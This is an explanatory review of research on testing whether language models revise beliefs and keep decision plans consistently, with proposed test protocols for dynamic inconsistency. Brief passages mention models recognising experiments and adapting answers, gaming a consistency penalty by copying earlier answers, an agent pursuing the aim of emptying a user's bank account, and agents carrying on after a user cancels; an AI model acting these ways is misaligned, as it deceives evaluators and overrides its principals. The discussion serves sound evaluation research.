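*AGM-Bench* tests how models revise beliefs that they either hold or don't hold, with no probabilities attached. It is named after a theory of belief revision by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In 2,400 synthetic scenarios, seven models nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they changed more of their beliefs than the information required, including unrelated ones.

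Models did worse when they had to revise their beliefs several times in a row. They kept information that the scenario had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance fell faster over a series. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that the original theory doesn't constrain how a revision should depend on earlier ones, so the benchmark takes its standards for a series from later work by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. These standards don't cover choices or payoffs, but an agent that loses an unrelated fact during an update may also lose the reason for its plan.

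### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

An agent that maximises expected utility has one probability for an event and uses it in all its forecasts and decisions. Pal and colleagues tested whether language models do this, using 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first asked a model for its probability, then showed it a market price and had it bet part of $100. If the model gives an event a 60% probability and the market price implies 45%, it should bet on yes.

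At most 79% of each model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. The stronger models, GPT-4o and both Gemini models, bet optimally on a fair coin at similar odds, so difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain their failure to follow their own probabilities. The bets weren't random either, because the models chose the same side about 85% to 90% of the time when the experimenters told them to maximise a different utility function.

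The models seem to have formed a second estimate when they bet, as the prompt told them to. Seeing the market price is a reason to move an estimate towards it but not past it, so a rational agent would usually still bet on the same side. The wording may also have affected the bets, because the printed prompt for the market questions has one worked example, a bet on yes, while the prompt for the coin has an example for each side. The result is evidence against the models using a single probability for both answers. It isn't a test of dynamic consistency, because no news arrives between the two answers that the model could have planned for.

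Pal and colleagues told the models which utility function to use, but Yamin and colleagues did not. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of an illness and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then tested two conditions.

The first condition is that the decision should carry no information about the patient beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 20 of those 40 are ill, but only 10 of the other 60 are, the model was using information missing from its stated probabilities. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards decisions that are better when the patient is ill. A computer searches for any set of utilities that would make the choices fit this pattern.

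Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if the same data could have come from a nearly rational agent whose real beliefs match the stated probabilities. The proof allows for random errors. It also covers some agents that guard against the worst case, so meeting the conditions wouldn't show that a model maximises expected utility.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first condition, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two reasoning levels. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition and only one clearly violated it.

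Newer models seem to do even better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time.

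Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. In one version, they told the model to act if the event was more than one-third likely. In another, they said that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, they offered the model a bet on the event at two to one. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, came close to the right threshold in all three versions. An agent that values bets by the low end of a range of probabilities would require a higher probability than the odds justify, so this is some evidence against strong ambiguity aversion in GPT-5.6 Terra. But the bets were all on the event happening, and Ellsberg's argument also requires bets against it. Each decision was also one-off, so the study didn't test whether models stick to a plan.

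The disagreement with Pal and colleagues is probably due in part to their models, which were no newer than Gemini 2.5. The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, since *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to take on contracts were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success. Models may be better at using a probability about their own work than one about a forecasting question that has a market price.

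Reasoning before acting also seems to help. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a text maze, where it had to fetch a key and open a door. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it believed it was, and its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given that estimated belief. The gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first.

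The estimated beliefs became vaguer after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer idea of the maze. In three cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked, then tried to move that way anyway. The size of the gap is only a rough estimate, because the estimated values predicted just 45% of moves in new positions, with four moves to choose from. The model also couldn't see its earlier moves, so the experiment compares beliefs with actions at a single step and can't show whether the model kept to a route.

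### When a model reads its own earlier answer

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to plan its bet on the three-colour urn, and it names black. The experimenter then announces that the ball isn't yellow and asks again in the same conversation, and the model picks black. It has kept its plan, but its earlier answer was still in its context when it chose. A model with no preference between the bets could have picked black at random the first time and then repeated it.

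Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how much a model's consistency depends on seeing its earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the experimenters had replaced it with "xx". It changed its mind 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see, but it changed some that it couldn't.

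Seeing its own earlier answer can make the model look better at updating. When that answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with it, the model's confidence fell 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. When the answer was visible, the model's final confidence was closer to the Bayesian value, because its bias toward its own answer offset its overreaction to the advice.

The model checks the earlier text against the question rather than blindly copying it. In another experiment, it had to pick the even number out of two, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its own correct answer. A choice between red and black has no correct answer to check against, so the earlier text may well have more influence there.

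Intermediate reasoning can also influence a model's choice, even when it comes from a different decision. When Okcu and colleagues inserted part of the model's reasoning about one move before another, the model's move followed the inserted reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two answers in the same conversation are therefore likely to agree more closely than answers from separate conversations.

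*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeating the previous action as a tendency separate from the model's preferences. With only one choice after the news, this tendency looks the same as McClennen's resoluteness, since both lead the model to pick black. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the plan carried out, because the repeating model gets the same 2/3 in the worst case as the resolute one. However, the repeating model gets this only while the plan stays in the context window.

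## How should an AI agent be tested for dynamic inconsistency?

A useful test must distinguish a model whose preferences change after it receives new information from one that chooses noisily, repeats its earlier answer or reacts to the wording of the prompt. Nobody seems to have published a full protocol for doing this with a language model. Steps below without a named source are proposals that nobody has yet tried on a language model.

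### Does the model dislike ambiguity?

An experimenter should first find out whether the model is averse to ambiguity, because a model that is neutral towards ambiguity gains nothing from hedging with a coin toss and so has no reason to change its choice after the coin lands. Using the same bag of 24 marbles, the experimenter can offer the model either a bet on blue for €5 or a lottery that wins €5 with probability 0.45, then offer the same choice with yellow in a separate context. A model that reliably takes the lottery both times is averse to ambiguity and isn't just breaking ties, because the lottery is worse than an even chance. The prompt should say that somebody filled the bag before anyone decided which colour would win, which rules out a rigged bag as a reason to take the lottery.

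Repeating the question with lotteries from 10% to 90% shows how strong the aversion is. The maxmin program with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 would switch to any lottery with more than a 40% chance of winning. The extreme lotteries also serve as controls, because a model that always keeps whatever it holds would pass every test of consistency but turn down a 90% chance of the prize.

An ambiguity-neutral model may still break its plans, for instance because it updates its beliefs incorrectly or reverses its preferences in the common-ratio problem. The comparisons are therefore still worth running, but ambiguity won't be the cause of any inconsistency in the results.

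### One comparison for each axiom

| Axiom | What the experimenter changes | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of order | Whether the toss comes before or after the draw | The model prefers the mixed bet to a 45% lottery only when the draw comes first |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | Whether known chances come in two stages or one | The model values the two-stage version less |
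| Dynamic consistency | Whether the model chooses before or after the news | The model plans to keep its bet, then swaps it |
| Consequentialism | What the bet would have paid in a case the news has ruled out | The model's choice after the news depends on that payment |

A test of reversal of order must prevent the model from changing its bet once it has chosen. Otherwise, a difference in results between the two orders could reflect what the model expects to do later.

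To test whether a model reduces compound lotteries, a tester can tell it that a computer picks one of three bags at random, with 0, 12 and 21 blue marbles out of 24. The overall chance of drawing blue is 33/72, or 46%. A model that reduces compound lotteries will prefer the bet on blue to any lottery with a lower chance of winning, while Seo's agent with the square root would switch to a lottery at 30%. The tester can also ask for the overall chance of blue in a separate context. If the model answers 46% but still chooses a 35% lottery over the bet, an arithmetic error doesn't explain its choice.

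To test dynamic consistency, the experimenter offers the model the bet "blue if heads, yellow if tails", which it can swap after the toss for a lottery with a 45% chance of winning. Before the toss, the experimenter asks for a binding plan to keep or swap the bet. The plan must cover both heads and tails, because the value of keeping the bet after one depends on what the model does after the other. In other contexts, the experimenter starts after the toss, with the coin showing heads, and asks the model whether to keep or swap. The maxmin program reverses its plan only if the lottery's chance of winning is between 40% and 50%, so the experimenter needs to try several lotteries.

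A test for consequentialism can use the three-colour urn. The tester announces that the ball isn't yellow, and the model then chooses between €5 if the ball is red and €5.20 if it is black. The extra 20 cents give a reason to choose black if the model treats the two colours as equally likely. In one version of the test a yellow ball would have paid €5, and in the other nothing. A consequentialist model chooses the same way in both.

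The three-colour urn is also a check on the experiment. A model with Ellsberg's preferences in that urn can't satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism for the announcement about yellow. If such a model seems to pass both tests, the experiment has probably missed something, perhaps because of noise or badly chosen prizes.

To test whether the model foresees its own reversals, the experimenter can offer, before the toss, to remove the option to swap in return for lowering the prize from €5 to €4.80. A sophisticated agent that expects to swap would accept. Naive and resolute agents would both decline because they expect to keep to their plans, but after the toss the naive agent would swap and the resolute one would not.

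### Separating the order of events from the order of the text

A story can mention events out of order, as in "somebody draws a marble after tossing a coin", which mentions the marble first although the toss happens first. Crossing the two orders gives four versions of the prompt. Suppose a model chose the mixed bet at these invented rates:

| | Coin mentioned first | Marble mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
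| Coin tossed first | 50% | 70% |
| Marble drawn first | 70% | 90% |

An experimenter who used only the two natural stories, with events told in the order they happen, would see 50% and 90% and report a 40-point gap, but the order of events accounts for only 20 of those points.

A story also leaves it unclear whether anyone tosses a coin, so some versions should use real draws. The model shouldn't make them itself. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to simulate a fair coin, and several gave nearly even results in one language but heavily favoured one side in another. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), a model's own values can silently influence a choice it is supposed to make at random.

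Letting the model write code doesn't fully solve this. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini models could run Python's random-number function, but their draws were still strongly biased, possibly because the tool kept restarting from the same seed (the number that determines the sequence). Taking the seed from the clock worked best with Gemini 3 Pro, although several calls at the same moment could still produce related numbers. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), which develops a way for models to simulate coin flips in words, acknowledges that an external sampler gives unbiased draws when available. The experimenter should therefore run the sampler and return each result through a tool.

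Tool calls also put the events in a real order. One call can report that somebody has drawn a marble, without giving its colour, and a later call can toss the coin. To show that nobody changed the marble afterwards, the experimenter can publish a code before the toss, computed from the marble's colour and a secret random string. The code doesn't reveal the colour, but the model can check it once the experimenter discloses the colour and the string. This would serve the same purpose as the sealed envelope in Baillon and colleagues' experiment. But the results of tool calls appear in the text in the order they happen, so real draws can't fully replace the four stories.

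### Rewording and disguising the bet

Mikaelson and colleagues provide a good example of how to vary the prompt. They asked each question 50 times and used 37 rewordings that kept the same information and 31 versions that added a sentence that should not affect a stable preference. They also varied the order of the options and the format of the answer. A test of dynamic consistency should do the same, and should also swap the colours and the option labels. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that a change in protocol could significantly alter the answers of all four models it tested in about half of its behavioural games.

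The recipient of the prize must stay the same throughout the test. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Kimi K3 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself but at 7.8 when choosing for a human. Eight of their nine models also changed their choices when the tokens determined something else, such as money or extra computing power, and nearly always became more cautious. If the planning prompt says "you" and the later prompt says "the user", the model may seem to break its plan when its choice changed only because the recipient did.

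Ellsberg's urns are also discussed widely in models' training data. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that models may repeat memorised material, or recognise an experiment and adapt their answers to it. One remedy is to disguise the bet, for example as a routing problem. A server sends each request to queue 1 or queue 2 with equal chance. Each request is of type X or type Y, in unknown proportion, and the model decides which type each queue will handle. Assigning X to queue 1 and Y to queue 2 is equivalent to the mixed bet, because every request then has an even chance of landing in the right queue, whatever the proportion.

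Changing a problem's structure shows whether the model is reasoning about it. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected value for which people will pay only a modest amount. In the server example, the experimenter could send 80% of requests to queue 1. The same setting would then no longer guarantee an even chance, and a model that still answers as if it did is probably repeating a familiar argument.

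### Fresh contexts and continued ones

Tests on language models can avoid the random incentive system and the hedge it creates. The model answers one question in each fresh context, and that question always counts, so there is no second bet in that context to combine with the first. An experiment with people would need a new subject for every answer to do the same.

The prompt should not mention the other contexts. A model told that "some copies of you will be asked about blue and others about yellow" might choose one policy for all the copies, and the random assignment of colours would then work like Raiffa's coin.

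Fresh contexts are less suitable for the choice after the news, since an agent in use normally remembers something. Five versions of that choice separate the possible reasons for sticking to a plan:

- **Continued conversation:** the model makes its plan, hears the news and chooses.
- **Fresh context with a note:** a new copy receives the plan as a note from an earlier call.
- **Fresh context with a false note:** the note gives the opposite plan.
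- **Fresh context with the history:** the copy learns what the original bet would have paid in every case, but sees no plan.
- **Fresh context without the history:** the copy learns only what it can still win.

If the model follows the false note as often as the true one, it is obeying notes rather than keeping a plan it has reason to prefer. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar swap to measure how much a model relied on its earlier answer. If the model keeps its bet when it knows the history but switches when it doesn't, its choice depends on what can no longer happen. This violates consequentialism, and the model will keep its plans only as long as its memory holds that information. Developers should also test their agent with the notes it actually writes, because those may leave out what the other branches would have paid.

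### Allowing for noise

Suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time, both when it plans and after the news. In a random pair of samples, the plan and the later choice will differ with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Suppose a model picks option A 80% of the time, both when it plans and when it later makes the choice. If the two answers are sampled independently, the choice will differ from the plan in 32% of trials, even though the model's preference hasn't changed. Two answers to the same planning question would differ just as often. Experimenters should therefore compare how often the model picks A when planning with how often it picks A when choosing, rather than count broken plans.

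Even these shares can differ for an agent that always uses the same utilities and probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that when a model answers with a single token, its choice rule is mathematically the same as adding a random error to each option's score and picking the highest. The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, determines the size of the errors. Suppose the scores are proportional to expected utility. A plan for heads matters only half the time, so two plans for heads differ in expected utility by half as much as the same two actions do once the coin has landed heads. If the model chooses A 80% of the time after heads, the odds are 4 to 1. Halving the gap reduces the odds to their square root, 2 to 1, so the model plans to choose A only 67% of the time, a 13-point difference that comes entirely from the random errors.

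Researchers studying the common-ratio problem face the same difficulty, because dividing all the chances by four also shrinks the gap between the options. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) distinguishes two tests. The weak test requires the agent to choose the safe option equally often in both problems. The strong test requires only that the agent choose it at least half the time in both or less than half the time in both. The rates of 67% and 80% above fail the weak test but pass the strong one.

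Whether the weak test is fair depends on where the noise comes from. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model of random expected utility, an agent's utility function varies from one choice to the next, but each choice maximises expected utility, so the shares are equal and the weak test gives the right answer. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the strong test gives the right answer under this model and many others, including the one with a random error added to each option. Of 143 experiments with people in an earlier survey, 79% showed the common-ratio effect by the weak test but 41% by the strong test.

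Noise remains a problem when a test asks for prices instead of choices. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues proposed such a test in 2024, comparing people's valuations of lotteries. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, under assumptions that had been used to criticise the weak test, a risk-averse expected utility maximiser's average valuations in the two problems could be any two positive amounts, because a curved utility function turns symmetric errors in utility into asymmetric errors in money.

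The strong test can't detect a fall from 80% to 55%, because both are above half. It also works only if the prizes are near the point where the agent's preference would reverse. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances on an imaginary agent whose preferences violate expected utility. Only 383, about 10%, made it reverse its choice. A good report would therefore give the shares at every lottery on the list and the differences between them, and treat a switch across 50% as the clearest sign of a changed preference.

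Setting the temperature to zero would make the answers look steady but hide how strong each preference is. A model that slightly favours A when planning and slightly favours B afterwards would switch every time, as if its preferences had reversed completely.

### Don't average over prompts first

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show how pooling different prompts can go wrong. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse, and tested whether the choices fitted a consistent ranking. Each model faced 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the models followed a single ranking at least half the time on every pair. They did so at least 90% of the time in only eight sets. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking,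 or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the model's answers in any single set.

A test of plans could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that with one wording, a model plans to keep its bet in 90% of trials but keeps it in only 10% after the news, and that another wording has the opposite effect. Averaged across the two wordings, both rates are 50%, so the model looks perfectly consistent. Experimenters should compare the plan with the later choice separately for each wording before measuring how common and how large the differences are.

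### How many samples are enough?

In the marble experiment with people, 33% chose a mixed bet when the draw came first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 28%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs the following number of samples in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 0.05² ≈ 1,300

Ge and colleagues sampled each prompt ten times and found that taking 50 samples made little difference to their conclusions. Ten samples are reasonable for sorting models into groups that differ greatly, but they aren't enough to detect a change of five percentage points. The strong test needs fewer samples than detecting such a change does, provided the true share isn't too close to 50%. About 190 samples give an 80% chance of showing that a true share of 60% is above 50%.

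The formula assumes independent samples, and 50 answers to the same wording aren't independent evidence about how the model responds to other wordings. Suppose the 1,300 samples consist of 50 for each of 26 wordings, and two answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.1. By the standard correction, the effective sample size is

1,300 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 220

It helps to use every wording under both timings, because any effect a wording has equally on both answers cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one timing's share from the other's. Adding new wordings also usually helps more than taking further samples of old ones.

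Researchers who find no difference in an experiment should report the smallest difference they could have detected. Helzner does this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a task about insurance claims. Raising the temperature had no clear effect on how closely the model's choices followed expected utility, but Helzner calculates that the effect would have had to be about 12 times as large as the estimate for the experiment to detect it reliably. The result is therefore inconclusive.

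### Testing a whole set of choices

Comparing two choices at a time can show that a model violates a particular axiom, but not that all its choices are consistent with one another. Andrews proposes testing the choices together, using theorems that give the exact conditions under which a finite set of choices could have come from an agent of a certain kind. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's 2015 paper *Savage in the Market* provides the theorem for subjective expected utility.

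In each problem, the model spends a budget on tickets. A ticket on a state pays €1 if that state occurs, and the prices change from one problem to the next. Let x be the number of tickets the agent buys on state s in problem t, and p their price. If it buys some tickets on every state and its utility function u is smooth, an expected utility maximiser buys until

μ(s) u′(x) = λ(t) p

μ(s) is the agent's probability for state s, u′(x) is its marginal utility of money when it has x, and λ(t) is the utility to it of an extra euro of budget in that problem.

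We now take pairs of purchases in which the first number of tickets is larger than the second, and divide the first price by the second. We choose the pairs so that every state, and every problem, appears equally often in first and second place. When we multiply the price ratios, the unknown μ's and λ's cancel and only the ratios of u′ remain. A risk-averse agent values extra money less when it already has more, so none of these ratios exceeds 1, and neither does the product of the price ratios. Echenique and Saito prove that, conversely, if no such set of pairs gives a product above 1, some probabilities and some concave utility function fit all the choices.

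A computer can check the condition by linear programming, which finds the best solution under a list of linear constraints. Andrews adds a score for choices that narrowly fail, based on how much the test must discount the differences between purchases before the violations disappear. Testers can pool choices made under different descriptions of the same problem, so that a model whose choices change with the wording gets a worse score. Andrews also recommends giving the model the same role throughout, because a forecaster and an investor may have different beliefs.

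Andrews found no published study that applied this condition to a language model. The closest work uses an easier test, which checks only whether some utility function, not necessarily an expected utility, fits the choices. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on average, higher than people did. But it divided its budget between only two goods, and more goods give a model more opportunities to contradict itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the results of such tests "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive".

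*Ever since Ellsberg* applies a similar approach to 154 people, who each divided 50 budgets between tickets on three states. They knew that one state had a probability of ⅓, but not how the other two shared the remaining ⅔. A subject's efficiency score for a theory is based on how much every budget must shrink before the choices fit that theory. A score of 0.9 means the budgets must shrink to 90% of their size, so the subject wasted, roughly, up to 10% of the money through inconsistency. Only 29% of subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities, compared with 68% for a broad class of rules that allows ambiguity aversion. The broader class fits more easily because it is more flexible, so the gap is an upper limit on how much ambiguity attitudes could explain.

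Helzner's method gives a graded score, α, for how closely an agent's choices fit expected utility, rather than testing for an exact fit. It assumes the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility). At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high α it almost always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. For GPT-4o on Ellsberg-style urns, the estimate of α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5, so the model chose the best option less reliably. The score is useful for measuring noise, but not for detecting ambiguity aversion.

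### What these tests miss about order

All these tests use only what a bet pays in each state, so they can't tell whether a coin lands before or after a draw. They can also give the same verdict on an agent that keeps its plans and one that doesn't. Consider these purchases from the three-colour urn, in which red has a probability of ⅓:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in the first problem | 3 | 2 | 6 |
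| Tickets | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Prices in the second problem | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Tickets | 8 | 2 | 6 |

In the first problem the agent buys more red than black although red costs more, so a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would have to think black less likely than red. In the second problem it would have to think yellow less likely than red. Since red has a probability of ⅓, black and yellow would each have a probability below ⅓, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to ⅔. *Ever since Ellsberg* uses an example of this form to show ambiguity aversion.

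However, Echenique and Saito's condition allows the agent to have any beliefs. An agent with logarithmic utility that wrongly gives red a probability of ½, and the other two colours ¼ each, would buy exactly these tickets. A maxmin agent whose probability for black ranges from 0.2 to about 0.47 would also buy them if its utility function is suitably curved, so these two problems can't distinguish between the agents.

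Adding an announcement to the test would reveal dynamic inconsistency. After the first purchase, the tester tells the agent that the ball isn't yellow and lets it trade red and black tickets at the same prices. The logarithmic agent updates its probability of red to ⅔, would still spend two thirds of the money on red, and makes no trade. Any other expected utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule also makes no trade, because the news multiplies all its remaining probabilities by the same factor. The maxmin agent's probability of black now ranges from 0.375 to 0.58. Because it holds more red tickets than black, its worst case is the highest probability of black, so it sells 0.8 red tickets to buy 1.2 black ones and ends up with 7.2 of each.

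The amount traded also measures dynamic inconsistency in monetary terms. The experimenter would have to repeat the exercise with many prices and announcements, and include a version without news to estimate how much of the trading is due to noise.

### Should developers train for consistency?

Each of these measures could also serve as a penalty in training, as Andrews proposes for the static ones. A computer can generate the problems and check the answers, so this training needs no human labels or record of what really happened. Earlier work suggests that training can help. In a 2025 study that Andrews cites, models trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions became harder to exploit through contradictory probabilities, although the training hadn't targeted consistency.

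The main objection is that an agent can be consistent whatever its aims are. The theorems guarantee that some probabilities and some utility function fit a consistent agent's choices, but Andrews warns that both could be terrible. An agent that wants to empty its user's bank account can satisfy every axiom of expected utility. An inconsistent agent with the same aim may drop the plan halfway or lose the money to a trader, so training it to be consistent could make it more dangerous. Consistency is a more sensible target once developers have other evidence that the agent's aims are good.

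A model can also avoid a penalty for broken plans by simply copying its earlier answer or ignoring the news. To prevent this, training would have to include plans that call for different actions after different news, and hide the earlier answer in some of the examples. It should also include cases where the user cancels the plan or something unforeseen happens. Otherwise the model might learn to carry on when it should stop. Developers would need to keep some stories and wordings out of training for testing, because a model that has learned to recognise urn problems may still break its plans when it manages a server.

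Developers must also decide which axiom to enforce. A penalty based on subjective expected utility would train away ambiguity aversion, which Andrews notes some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. Developers who want to keep ambiguity aversion can't penalise every violation of both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. For an agent that works on long tasks, it probably makes more sense to penalise broken plans and let the agent consider what can no longer happen. Developers would then have to test the model together with the agent's record of its plan and the untaken branches.
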